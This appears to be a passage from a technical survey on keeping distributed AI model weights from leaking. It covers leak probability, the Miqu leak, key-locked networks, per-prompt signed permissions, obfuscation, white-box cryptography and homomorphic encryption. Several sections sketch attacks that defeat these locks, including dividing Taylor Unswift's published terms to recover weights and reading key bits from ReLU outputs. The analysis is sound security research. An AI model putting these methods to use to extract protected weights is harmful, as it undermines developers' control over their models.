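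Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model that Sun and colleagues listed among their successes was 20 MB, and the models did jobs such as tracking faces and reading identity cards. The plaintext argument applies to models of any size, though, and phones now run language models too. A 2026 survey of AI on phones, also titled *SoK*, gives the smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4 as an example. It concludes that existing defenses offer only partial protection and slow the models down or make them harder to deploy.

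### The chance that someone leaks

A developer with many customers does not need to misjudge most of them to lose control of a model. Suppose each of n recipients leaks a plaintext copy with probability p, independently of the others. Each recipient keeps the copy private with probability 1 − p, so all of them do so with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

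1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the probability that nobody leaks them is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. The probability of at least one leak is therefore about 63%.

| Recipients (n) | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
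| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Keeping the overall risk below 5% with 1,000 recipients would require p to be at most about 0.005%, or one in 19,500, and nobody can measure a customer's trustworthiness that precisely.

Recipients also differ in risk. Ten hospitals with a 0.1% risk each create a combined risk of about 1%. Adding one careless customer with a 10% risk raises the total to about 11%, so turning away the riskiest applicant can matter more than limiting the number of low-risk ones.

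The formula assumes that customers leak independently, which would no longer hold if someone published an attack. Suppose the only risk were a 0.1% chance that somebody discovers a working attack, after which every customer leaks. Each customer would still have a 0.1% chance of leaking, but the chance of at least one leak would also be 0.1%, whether there were ten customers or 10,000. The developer would then gain little from having fewer customers and much more from stronger protection. In practice both kinds of risk exist, because some people leak for their own reasons and others leak only once a tool is available.

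In January 2024, a language model leaked without anyone having to break a technical protection. A link to the model, which was unknown at the time and called Miqu, appeared on the message board 4chan. Early tests by users suggested that it was at least about as good as the strongest open model from the French company Mistral. According to The Decoder, it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat reported that some people suspected Mistral itself had released the model as a stunt.

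In a post dated January 31 and reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch said Mistral had distributed this old model "quite openly", so the incident does not show how a carefully guarded model would fare.

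Mistral had chosen only a few customers, but the leak shows that n should count everyone at those customers who could copy the file, along with anyone able to break into their systems. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning that it stored each weight with fewer bits to make the file smaller. Quantizing a model usually lowers its quality somewhat, yet users still found the copy impressive. The copy also carried a watermark, but this didn't stop people from downloading it.

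### Moving a terabyte

Even very large models are small enough to leak. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A 1 Gbit/s line can send that in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The calculation assumes the line runs at full speed throughout. At 100 Mbit/s the same transfer takes about 22 hours, which is inconvenient but not much of a barrier. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits halves both times. A person inside the building could also carry the model out on a portable drive.

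A developer that hosts its own model can limit how much data leaves its servers and investigate an unexplained terabyte-sized transfer. When the model runs at a customer's site, the customer controls the network. A hospital, for example, could set the same limits to catch a dishonest employee, but the developer cannot rely on them if the hospital itself wants to leak the model.

### What happened to films and games

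Makers of films, music and computer games tried to lock copies on customers' machines long before AI developers did. Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" for all the ways people share such copies, from handing floppy disks to friends to file-sharing services. They assumed that any widely distributed work will reach some users in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if that is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link those users.

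If the assumptions hold, a lock can delay the moment when a work enters the darknet but has no effect after that.

DVDs, which film companies encrypted with a system called CSS, became the standard example. Every player had to decrypt the disc to show the film. Programmers worked out how CSS operated and wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools.

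Biddle and colleagues called systems like CSS vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" attacks, because what an attacker learns from one player works on all the others. They reported that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed by then. Locks on digital media had typically lasted for months to years, which can still be valuable to the publisher of a new game. DVDs were a huge commercial success even though CSS failed.

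A license server that wraps the model key separately for each customer, as described in the previous section, avoids part of this weakness, because stealing one customer's private key does not reveal anyone else's. But all customers receive the same model, so, as with films, once one customer posts the plaintext, the other keys no longer protect anything.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to using the copy. Biddle and colleagues list "ubiquitous rendering devices" among the things a darknet needs, meaning equipment that lets ordinary people enjoy what they have copied. Any laptop can play a film, but few people have a machine at home that can run a trillion-parameter model. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone need 1 TB of memory, which would take 13 GPUs with 80 GB each.

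This shortage of hardware gives limited protection, because a company or a state can buy the GPUs and an individual can rent them. Somebody who runs the leaked model can also offer it over the internet to users who have no special equipment. Smaller models fit on an ordinary computer or even a phone, which are nearly as common as DVD players.

File size has been a temporary obstacle to copying before. When Biddle and colleagues wrote their paper, file sharing worked very well for songs, but only determined or very price-conscious people downloaded films that they could rent for a few dollars. Faster connections and cheaper storage have since made a film a small download. A developer that relies on its model's size for protection assumes that the model will not become similarly easy to download during its useful life.

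The number and type of customers may matter more. The darknet argument is about works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and Biddle and colleagues exclude military and industrial secrets from it. They expected companies to mostly obey the law and to police their own networks. They also thought even a weak lock could be highly effective where copies circulate only within small, isolated groups. The argument therefore applies more to a model that anyone can unlock for a fee, much like a DVD, than to one delivered to ten vetted hospitals, which is closer to an industrial secret.

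Model weights are also easier to protect than films in one respect, because the user needs only the model's answers. A film has to be shown unencrypted to be of any use, and a viewer can always record the screen with a camera. Decrypted weights could in principle stay inside the processor permanently, provided that the processor can resist tampering by its owner.

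## Models trained or altered to work only with a key

A key-dependent model has its protection built into the network itself, whereas encryption protects the file that holds the model. Anyone can load the published weights into ordinary software and run them, but the answers are poor unless the user supplies a secret key. The key might be a string of bits, a set of images or a small group of missing weights.

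The published weights can sit in ordinary memory, so the developer can concentrate on protecting the much smaller key.

Researchers have mostly tested the idea on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Two standard tests are CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and CIFAR-100, which has 100, so random guessing is right 10% and 1% of the time respectively. An ideal lock reduces accuracy to these levels for anyone without the key and leaves it unchanged for anyone who has it.

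### Encrypting, shuffling or removing weights

A developer can add the lock after training. *Deep-Lock* (2020) derives a separate key k<sub>i</sub> for each weight w<sub>i</sub> from one master key. It combines the two with XOR, an operation that flips the weight's bits wherever the key has a 1, and passes the result through a fixed substitution table S:

w<sub>i</sub>′ = S(w<sub>i</sub> ⊕ k<sub>i</sub>)

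An authorized user reverses both steps with the master key. With the wrong key, the network classifies pictures at random. The method works on existing networks without changing their structure. But because it is a form of encryption, the true weights reappear when the user runs the model.

A developer can also shuffle the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The developer publishes W′ = WP, where the key P is a matrix that reorders the columns of W. Without the key, the layer computes WPx, so weights multiply the wrong inputs. A user who knows P can undo the shuffle, because W′P<sup>−1</sup>x = Wx. A layer with 1,000 inputs has about 4 × 10<sup>2567</sup> possible orders, so nobody will find the right one by guessing.

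Some schemes change only a few influential weights, which keeps the key small. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes three. AdvParams adds carefully chosen errors to selected weights, NNSplitter moves a small block of weights into protected storage, and CoreLocker disables the most important channels. Each scheme's key contains the original values and their positions.

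### Training with the key

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, used the key during training instead. A neuron normally adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function f. In their scheme, a key bit k<sub>j</sub> decides the sign of neuron j's sum:

a<sub>j</sub> = f((−1)<sup>k<sub>j</sub></sup> (w<sub>j</sub>·x + b<sub>j</sub>))

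Here x is the input, w<sub>j</sub> holds the neuron's weights and b<sub>j</sub> is a constant. The neuron works normally if k<sub>j</sub> is 0, but the sum changes sign first if k<sub>j</sub> is 1. Training adjusts the weights to this pattern of signs, so the model gives poor answers under any very different pattern.

The developer posts the weights publicly, and authorized customers run them on hardware with the key inside the chip. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73 to 80 percentage points, depending on the network and the dataset. *RBNN* (2021), a rival design for small devices, points out that the device needs secure storage for the key and that the developer must know the key before training. Giving each customer a different key would therefore mean training the model again for each one.

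*Authority Backdoor* (2025) makes the key part of the input. The developer trains the network to answer accurately only when each picture comes with a hardware-specific trigger. The paper's threat model includes an attacker who knows about the defense and searches for a substitute trigger.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, wanted a way to prove who owns a network, but one version of their method also works as a lock. Many image networks slide small grids of weights W over a picture X, an operation called convolution (written ∗), and then rescale the result:

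O = γ(W ∗ X) + β

Usually the file simply stores γ and β. A passport layer calculates them from the weights and two secret arrays of numbers, the passports P<sub>γ</sub> and P<sub>β</sub>:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P<sub>γ</sub>), β = Avg(W ∗ P<sub>β</sub>)

To make the passports, Fan and colleagues fed 20 images through a trained network, recorded each layer's responses, and picked one of the 20 at random for each layer. A randomly generated passport produces the wrong γ and β, and accuracy drops to the level of guessing.

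In the version that locks the model, users receive the passport and need it for every answer, which slows inference by about 10%. In the other two versions, the published network runs without a passport, and the owner keeps one as evidence in case of a dispute.

A partly wrong passport can still preserve most of a network's accuracy, whereas with good encryption, one wrong bit in the key makes the result useless. Fan and colleagues encoded a short sentence in the signs of γ and then garbled several of its letters. The network still scored over 82% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 91% for the correct sentence and 11% for a completely wrong one. An attacker can therefore tell when a guess is getting closer and improve it step by step.

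### A lock that survives updates

Companies often fine-tune models (train them further on new data), which can repair the damage done by a lock. Wang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned locked copies of ResNet-152, an image network with about 60 million weights, on three new tasks. The copies locked with AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker then scored between 76% and 93% without a key.

Their own scheme, AdaLoc, avoids this by confining all further training to the key:

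1. The developer ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and selects the top 5%.
2. The positions S and values θ<sub>i</sub> of the selected weights become the key, κ = {(i, θ<sub>i</sub>) : i ∈ S}.
3. To lock the model, the developer sets every weight in S to zero. To unlock it, the user writes the values back.
4. To update the model, the developer trains only the weights in S and leaves the rest frozen.

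Updates change only the key and never the locked file, so customers need a new key rather than a new copy of the whole model. Training only the key matched or beat training all the weights in most of the image tests, but scored up to eight points lower on one language task.

Removing the key cut a Vision Transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 1.2%. It also cut the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 87.2% to 25.3% when sorting news into four topics, about the same as guessing.

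Wang, Ma and colleagues also argue theoretically that if the lock removes the largest weights, a fraction α of those in each of L layers, their bound on how much the output varies is multiplied by (1 − α)<sup>L</sup>. With α = 0.05 and 12 layers, that factor is 0.54, and roughly halving the variation would hardly make a model useless. The real effect is stronger because the largest weights matter more than the formula assumes, but the main evidence for the lock comes from the experiments.

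A key containing 5% of a model's weights is too big for secure memory if the model is large. Wang, Ma and colleagues put the secure memory typically available to a trusted application at about 10 MB. At 8 bits per weight, that would hold the key to a model with 200 million weights, but the key to a trillion-weight model would take up 50 GB.

### What an authorized user can save

An authorized user can share the key, and every scheme above also lets someone who knows the key produce a model that no longer needs it.

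With AdaLoc, unlocking restores the original network, which the user can then copy. With passports, γ and β do not depend on the input image, so the user can calculate them once, store them in the model file and discard the passport. Fan and colleagues list the burden of guarding passports as a drawback of giving them to users.

With key-dependent signs, a user who knows the key can reverse the signs of w<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> wherever k<sub>j</sub> is 1 and save an ordinary network. Chakraborty and colleagues put the key in the chip to keep it from the user, but a chip that writes each layer's outputs to ordinary memory could reveal it. For example, ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the user calculates from the published weights that a neuron's sum is positive, but the output is zero, the key bit must be 1. One or two suitable prompts per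 neuron would be enough.

In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Pasquini (2020) extracted key bits from a different key-based network designed to withstand malicious attacks. The extraction took relatively little effort with full access to the model.

Wang, Ma and colleagues assume that a trusted component guards the key and that the attacker has only a locked copy. Ordinary encryption already protects against that attacker, and it does not leave 95% of the weights readable. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest changing the key after each update so that an exposed key will not unlock later versions, though this cannot disable a copy that is already unlocked. Some cryptographic designs instead require new permission for every query, so the customer never holds a reusable key.

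### Retraining without the key

Someone who has only the locked weights can try to repair them with training data. The table shows the best accuracy two schemes' designers reached when they attacked their own locks. The passport networks, AlexNet with about 2.5 million weights and ResNet-18 with about 11 million, are much smaller than ResNet-152.

| Scheme and network | Test | With key | Without key | Attacker's data | After attack |
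|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport, AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | about 10% | All training data | 84% |
| Passport, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | about 10% | All training data | 70% |
| AdaLoc, ResNet-152 | Fashion-MNIST (10 types of clothing) | 92.6% | 10.0% | Up to 20% | 28.3% |
| AdaLoc, ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 10.0% | Up to 20% | 26.6% |
| AdaLoc, ResNet-152 | CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 1.0% | Up to 20% | 6.1% |

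Fan and colleagues count the defense as successful when a forged passport gives AlexNet 84% accuracy. Under their rules, a passport for AlexNet proves ownership only if accuracy stays within three points of the original, and the forged passport loses seven. However, 84% accuracy may be enough for a thief who only wants to classify images.

Later attackers needed less data. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) describes a way to find working substitute passports with less than 10% of the training data. As possible remedies, it suggests hiding the positions of the passport layers under a secret key or embedding the owner's mark in the network's activations instead of its weights.

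AdaLoc's figures look much better, but the attack may have been weak. An attacker who discarded the locked weights and trained a small classifier from scratch on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set (10,000 pictures) should score well above 26.6%. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and relied on the earlier analysis of CoreLocker for pruning, distillation and added modules. They left open what an attacker could do by exploiting the rule that selects the key.

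Chakraborty and colleagues report that their scheme resists fine-tuning, and *Deep-Lock* makes the same claim for its own. The fairest test of such claims is to compare an attacker who has the locked weights with one who has the same data but no locked weights. If both reach the same accuracy, the locked weights gave the first attacker no advantage, which is the best result a lock can achieve. Even then, the lock may offer little protection for a small image classifier, because training a replacement is cheap. Replacing a leading language model is far more expensive, so a locked copy with most of its weights intact could save an attacker a lot of money.

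### Releasing weights that run slowly

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) distinguishes hard locks, which aim to prevent unauthorized use, from soft locks, which only make the model slower or less accurate for unauthorized users. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose a kind of soft lock for language models. Anyone can run the released model and get essentially the original answers, but slowly. No key speeds it up, so a user who wants full speed has to ask the developer for the original weights.

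The method changes part of each layer of the language model. In its original form, this part computes output number i as:

y<sub>i</sub> = ⟨W<sub>i</sub>, Act(z + b)⟩ + c<sub>i</sub>

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Act is the activation function, z comes from the layer's input, and W<sub>i</sub>, b and c<sub>i</sub> are the weights to hide. The developer replaces Act with a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point z<sub>0</sub> by adding up powers of the distance from that point. For n of 1 or more, the developer publishes:

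Θ<sub>i,n</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> ⊙ Act<sup>(n)</sup>(z<sub>0</sub> + b) / n!

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and Act<sup>(n)</sup> is the nth derivative of Act. The term for n = 0 also absorbs c<sub>i</sub>. The user then computes:

y<sub>i</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>n=0..N</sub> ⟨Θ<sub>i,n</sub>, (z − z<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n</sup>⟩

Each extra term brings the answer closer to the original but takes about as much arithmetic as the part it replaces. For each model, the next table uses the number of terms that roughly restored its original accuracy. A token is a word or part of a word.

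| Model | N | Time per token, before and after | Slowdown | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 0.031 s, 0.134 s | 4.32× | 44.0%, 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 0.030 s, 0.262 s | 8.73× | 46.1%, 46.0% |
| Phi-2 | 8 | 0.023 s, 0.089 s | 3.87× | 38.8%, 38.6% |

The delay is meant to deter large-scale unauthorized use, such as a company building a commercial service on the model. At these speeds, a 500-token answer from Llama-3-8B takes 67 seconds instead of about 16, so a business with thousands of customers would need more than four times the hardware. The delay is a much weaker deterrent to someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions, since an answer of that length would take only about 50 seconds longer.

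Wang, Chuang and colleagues expect users to test the slow model on their private data and then request the original weights under a contract. After that, the developer can only use watermarks to detect sharing.

Users can also reduce the delay by leaving out terms. With N = 2, Llama-3-8B ran 2.19 times slower than the original and still averaged 43.4%.

To test whether an attacker could restore full speed, the researchers replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to relearn them. After fine-tuning on the test subjects, Mistral-7B averaged only 7.8%. It scored 12% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%. A score worse than guessing suggests that the training went wrong, so the result is weak evidence of what a competent attacker could do. The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the original's outputs, but it ended up repeating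 one meaningless word.

The formulas point to an easier attack that needs no training data. Wang, Chuang and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly work out the original weights from the published numbers. But dividing one published term by another, entry by entry, cancels W<sub>i</sub>:

2Θ<sub>i,2</sub> / Θ<sub>i,1</sub> = Act″(z<sub>0</sub> + b) / Act′(z<sub>0</sub> + b)

The activation function is public and the developer publishes z<sub>0</sub>, so b is the only unknown. An attacker could solve for the entries of b one at a time, using the later terms to rule out false solutions, and then recover W<sub>i</sub> by dividing Θ<sub>i,1</sub> by Act′(z<sub>0</sub> + b). The restored layers would run at their original speed. The researchers report two attacks, both of which use the harder method of relearning the weights from data.

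### Evidence from current language models

The newest large language model in these results is Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024. AdaLoc's language tests used BERT and two similar models to classify text, not generate it. Wang, Ma and colleagues leave generative models to future work and warn that abilities may be spread more widely across the weights in such models, which could make a small key less stable.

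## What cryptography can protect without trusted hardware

A developer could authorize one prompt at a time instead of giving users a reusable key. Cryptographers have also looked for ways to hide how a program works from the person running it, to compute on weights that stay encrypted, and to build programs that nobody can copy. These methods rely on mathematics, or on quantum physics for the uncopyable programs, instead of a chip that stores secrets its owner can't read.

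### A signed permission for every prompt

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines a model that anyone may download and run, but that answers well only with the owner's permission. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", where "loyal" means that a lock enforces the owner's rules before the model answers. Let M be the original model, M<sub>oml</sub> the locked one and x a prompt. Getting an answer takes three steps.

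1. The user calculates h(x), a short value tied to the prompt, such as a hash, and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, it signs h(x) with its secret key k and returns the signature, p<sub>x</sub> = σ(h(x), k). This is the permission.
3. The user runs M<sub>oml</sub> on the prompt and the permission together.

The definition also sets limits on quality and cost. If d measures how far apart two answers are, then:

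- With a valid permission, d(M<sub>oml</sub>(x, p<sub>x</sub>), M(x)) ≤ ε<sub>utility</sub>, so the answer stays close to the original.
- With an invalid permission p, d(M<sub>oml</sub>(x, p), M(x)) > ε<sub>robust</sub>, where ε<sub>robust</sub> is larger than ε<sub>utility</sub>.
- An authorized answer takes at most 1 + ε<sub>overhead</sub> times as much computing as the original model would need.

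Each permission works for only one prompt. To revoke a customer's access, the owner stops signing, and the revocation takes effect at the next new prompt without a lease or a clock. However, the customer loses offline use. A hospital whose connection failed could only repeat prompts that the owner had already approved.

Hiding prompts from the model's owner also limits the owner's control over how the model is used. An owner who sees only a hash of each prompt can count a customer's prompts or refuse them all, but cannot tell a question about influenza from one about biological weapons.

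Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can inspect and change every part of M<sub>oml</sub> and can obtain permissions for N prompts. They then define security through two games:

- **Extraction:** The attacker produces a separate model M′ that needs no permission. They win if M′ comes within ε<sub>utility</sub> of the original on a new, randomly drawn prompt.
- **Forgery:** The attacker receives a new prompt and invents a permission for it. They win if M<sub>oml</sub> accepts the forgery and gives an answer that close to the original.

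A lock is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a small chance of winning either game.

The simplest design shows why both games matter. The developer wraps the model M in a program that returns M(x) only if the signature is valid. With a good signature scheme, nobody can forge a permission. But the attacker can find and delete the check and keep M, so the wrapper fails the extraction game.

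Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's arithmetic so that removing it would be as hard as training the model again. One suggestion is to change the ReLU activation function, which normally returns the larger of its input z and 0, so that it returns the larger of z and 1 − v, where v is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Without a valid signature, every input below 1 becomes 1, and the errors spread through the network.

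An attacker who finds these places can set v to 1 in all of them. The developer can hide them with dummy code, tangled control flow and other common programming tricks, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to find them eventually.

### How many answers give the model away

Cheng and colleagues prove that no such lock is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions. If the number of possible prompts is finite, the attacker can request every answer and store them in a table. Otherwise, they can keep collecting answers and training a new model on them until its error is as small as they like.

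This rules out an absolute guarantee, but no real attacker could build the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts just ten tokens long.

A second theorem deals with a limited number of answers. Suppose the attacker knows which family of models M belongs to, and let D be the family's pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns its members can fit. The attacker collects N randomly drawn prompts with their authorized answers and picks the member that fits them best. For some constant C, the average squared error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if:

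N ≥ C (D + log(1/δ)) / ε<sup>2</sup>

To prevent this, an owner would have to sign fewer permissions than that across all customers combined, since customers could pool their answers.

The theorem shows that enough authorized answers reveal the model, however good the lock is. The formula gives a number of answers that is sufficient for the attack, but fewer may also be enough, so staying below that number isn't necessarily safe. The theorem also doesn't account for how long the attacker would need to find the model that best fits the answers.

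For large models, the limit may be too high to help. The pseudo-dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. If D were 8 billion and ε were 0.1, D/ε<sup>2</sup> would be 800 billion answers, before multiplying by the unknown C. Someone may need far fewer answers to copy only a model's skill at one task by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

The remaining theorem is more hopeful. It derives a lock that resists both extraction and forgery from a powerful tool called indistinguishability obfuscation.

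### Making a program unreadable

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand the code. With a perfect obfuscator, the developer could publish an obfuscated version of the simple wrapper, and an attacker could not separate the model from the check.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, gave this idea a precise meaning. An obfuscated program should be a virtual black box, so that having the code is no more useful than being able to try inputs and see the outputs. For a program C and its obfuscated form O(C), every efficient attacker A must have an efficient counterpart S such that:

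| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S<sup>C</sup> = 1] | ≤ α

Here A examines the code and answers a yes-or-no question about it, with 1 meaning yes. S must answer the same question knowing only the size of C and the results of running it. The difference α must shrink extremely quickly as programs get larger.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can ensure, for all programs, that having the code reveals no more than being able to run it on chosen inputs. In the simplest form of the argument, a program has two parts that share the secret numbers a and b. The first part returns b if its input is a, and otherwise returns 0. The second part takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns yes if the result is b. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the first part to the second and get a yes. Someone who can only try inputs would have to guess a, so they cannot distinguish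 this program from one whose first part always returns 0.

Barak and colleagues admit that their counterexample is somewhat contrived, and it does not prove that a language model is impossible to obfuscate. But under widely believed assumptions, their result also covers shallow circuits made of threshold gates, so limiting obfuscation to simple programs does not necessarily avoid the problem. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total is large enough, like a basic artificial neuron.

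Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) gives a weaker guarantee. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, such as one that calculates x<sup>2</sup> − 1 and another that calculates (x − 1)(x + 1), nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated program was made from. This does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program that computes the same function reveals the secret, the obfuscated program will too.

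For years, every construction of iO assumed that some newly invented mathematical problem was hard, and researchers later solved several of these problems. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) instead uses four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Two concern the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain errors, and the others concern a type of elliptic-curve group and a very simple generator of random-looking bits. If all four hold in the strong form that the proof requires, iO exists for every circuit of practical size.

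Cheng and colleagues apply iO to the wrapper. They argue that any attack that strips the check from the obfuscated wrapper would also work on an obfuscated program that does the same job but has the check and the model thoroughly mixed together. They call this a contradiction, but it is one only if the mixed program resists the attack. They assume this without constructing such a program or showing why it would resist, so their case for extraction resistance has a gap. Their argument against forgery is stronger, because a successful forger would have broken the signature scheme.

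Even with a complete proof, an obfuscated language model would not be usable. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB program. A program with a 4-bit input has only 16 possible inputs, so its outputs would fit in a 16-row table.

In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) trace much of the overhead to an encryption step that earlier schemes apply recursively for each input bit, and they replace it with matrix multiplication. They still describe iO as far from practical. The roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project backed by the Ethereum Foundation, lists obfuscation for at least 64 bits among its 2026 goals and marks the project as 10% complete. Sixty-four bits can hold eight characters of plain English text, while an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 128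 billion bits.

### Keys hidden in published code

White-box cryptography has the smaller goal of hiding one secret key inside a program that the attacker can run, inspect and alter. Companies sell software that they say does this. Since 2017, the WhibOx contests have invited programmers to post such programs and attackers to extract the keys.

The first contest used AES, the encryption method that Tessera uses for model weights, with a 128-bit key. The source code could be up to 50 MB, which left plenty of room to hide the key, and the program had to run in about a second. *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) reports that attackers broke all 94 entries, one of which was invalid. Only 13 entries survived long enough to earn points.

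Treff then examined which entries an attacker could break automatically, with little or no study of the code. In one such attack, the attacker records the values a program handles during many runs and searches them for statistical traces of the key. In another, the attacker introduces errors into the calculation and compares the faulty outputs with the correct ones.

Designers did better in 2019, when three of 27 AES programs survived the contest, although attackers broke them later. In 2021 the organizers switched to ECDSA, a standard method for digital signatures. Attackers recovered the keys from all 97 entries, each within two days. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (2022), which a team of attackers and a team of designers wrote together, notes that researchers had published little on protecting ECDSA. The fourth contest, in 2024, used ECDSA again.

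| Contest | Secret to hide | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES key | 94 | All broken |
| 2019 | AES key | 27 | 3 survived the contest, but attackers broke them later |
| 2021 | ECDSA signing key | 97 | All broken within two days |

Participants could stay anonymous, and companies may have kept their best designs to themselves, so the contests do not prove that every commercial product is weak. They also do not test OML directly, because an OML model contains only the public key for checking signatures, while the owner keeps the signing key. The contests test whether programmers can hide something small in code that a skilled attacker controls, and a developer who obfuscates the check in a locked model faces a similar problem. The developer's problem may be harder, because the attacker can disable the check without finding a key.

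### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Adding an encrypted 2 to an encrypted 3 gives an encrypted 5, and whoever does the addition learns none of these numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows both addition and multiplication, which are enough to approximate a neural network.

In Cheng and colleagues' version, the owner encrypts the weights under a public key and publishes them. The user encrypts the prompt under the same key and runs the model on it, which produces an encrypted answer. Only the owner has the private key, so the user must send the answer back with a valid permission for the owner to decrypt it.

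The weights never appear as plaintext on the user's machine, which avoids the basic weakness of ordinary encryption. The user could copy the encrypted model, but the owner would still have to decrypt every answer from every copy. If the owner refused or went out of business, all the copies would become useless.

The owner also has to know what it is decrypting, because a dishonest user could submit some of the encrypted weights in place of an answer. The user could disguise them by adding an encrypted random number, then subtract that number from the decrypted result to recover the weights. A proof that the user ran the model would guard against this, but Cheng and colleagues list it as optional.

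Language models add another complication because they produce one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Unless the encrypted computation also chooses the tokens, the user must contact the owner once per token, which means 500 times for a 500-token answer.

Cheng and colleagues put the overhead of FHE at 1,000 to 100,000 times the normal computation, and consider it infeasible for full language models. In the *Taylor Unswift* experiments, an unprotected Llama-3-8B needed 16 seconds for 500 tokens. The same task would take more than four hours if it ran 1,000 times slower, and about 18 days if it ran 100,000 times slower. FHE can also reduce accuracy, because some schemes work only with whole numbers, and the developer has to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials.

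To reduce the overhead, Cheng and colleagues suggest encrypting only a small part of the model and obfuscating the rest. An attacker who gets past the obfuscation must still buy enough answers to train a replacement for the encrypted part. If each answer cost one cent and the replacement took a million answers, the attacker would pay $10,000 plus the cost of training. The owner can raise the price or encrypt more of the model, but honest customers would pay more or wait longer.

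A related method, functional encryption, would let the user decrypt only the model's answer. The owner would still have to encrypt each prompt but would not need to decrypt the result. According to Cheng and colleagues, functional encryption works for only a very small set of functions and does not scale.

FHE has become faster. In November 2026 the encryption company Belfort released Bel-0, a preview service that runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts. Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it produces about two tokens a second on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, after a wait of up to five seconds. A 500-token answer would take a little over four minutes. De Poorter says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, but still much slower than the same model without encryption, and that people should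 use Bel-0 only with test data.

These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which called such methods too immature, may soon be out of date for small models. Bel-0 does not bring locked weights much closer, because it protects the other party rather than the owner of the weights.

| | OML with FHE | Bel-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The user | The service provider |
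| Who can decrypt the answer | The model's owner | The user |
| What the encryption hides | The weights, from the user | The prompt and answer, from the provider |

Llama 3.1's weights are public, so Belfort has no reason to hide them. Encrypting the weights as well would make the model even slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

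In OML's version, the owner reads every answer, and the user supplies all the computing power. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not protect the user's privacy unless the owner adds a TEE on its side. A customer who needs the owner's help for every answer and cannot keep the answers private might as well use an ordinary hosted model, which would be far faster. If services like Bel-0 became cheap, a developer could keep its weights on its own servers and still offer customers privacy, instead of distributing a locked copy.

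### Programs that cannot be copied

Obfuscation and FHE make a copied file less useful, but they don't prevent copying. A computer can duplicate any file, including an encrypted or obfuscated one, because it can read an ordinary bit without changing it and write the same bit elsewhere. Measuring a quantum state, however, generally disturbs it, and no physical process can duplicate an unknown quantum state.

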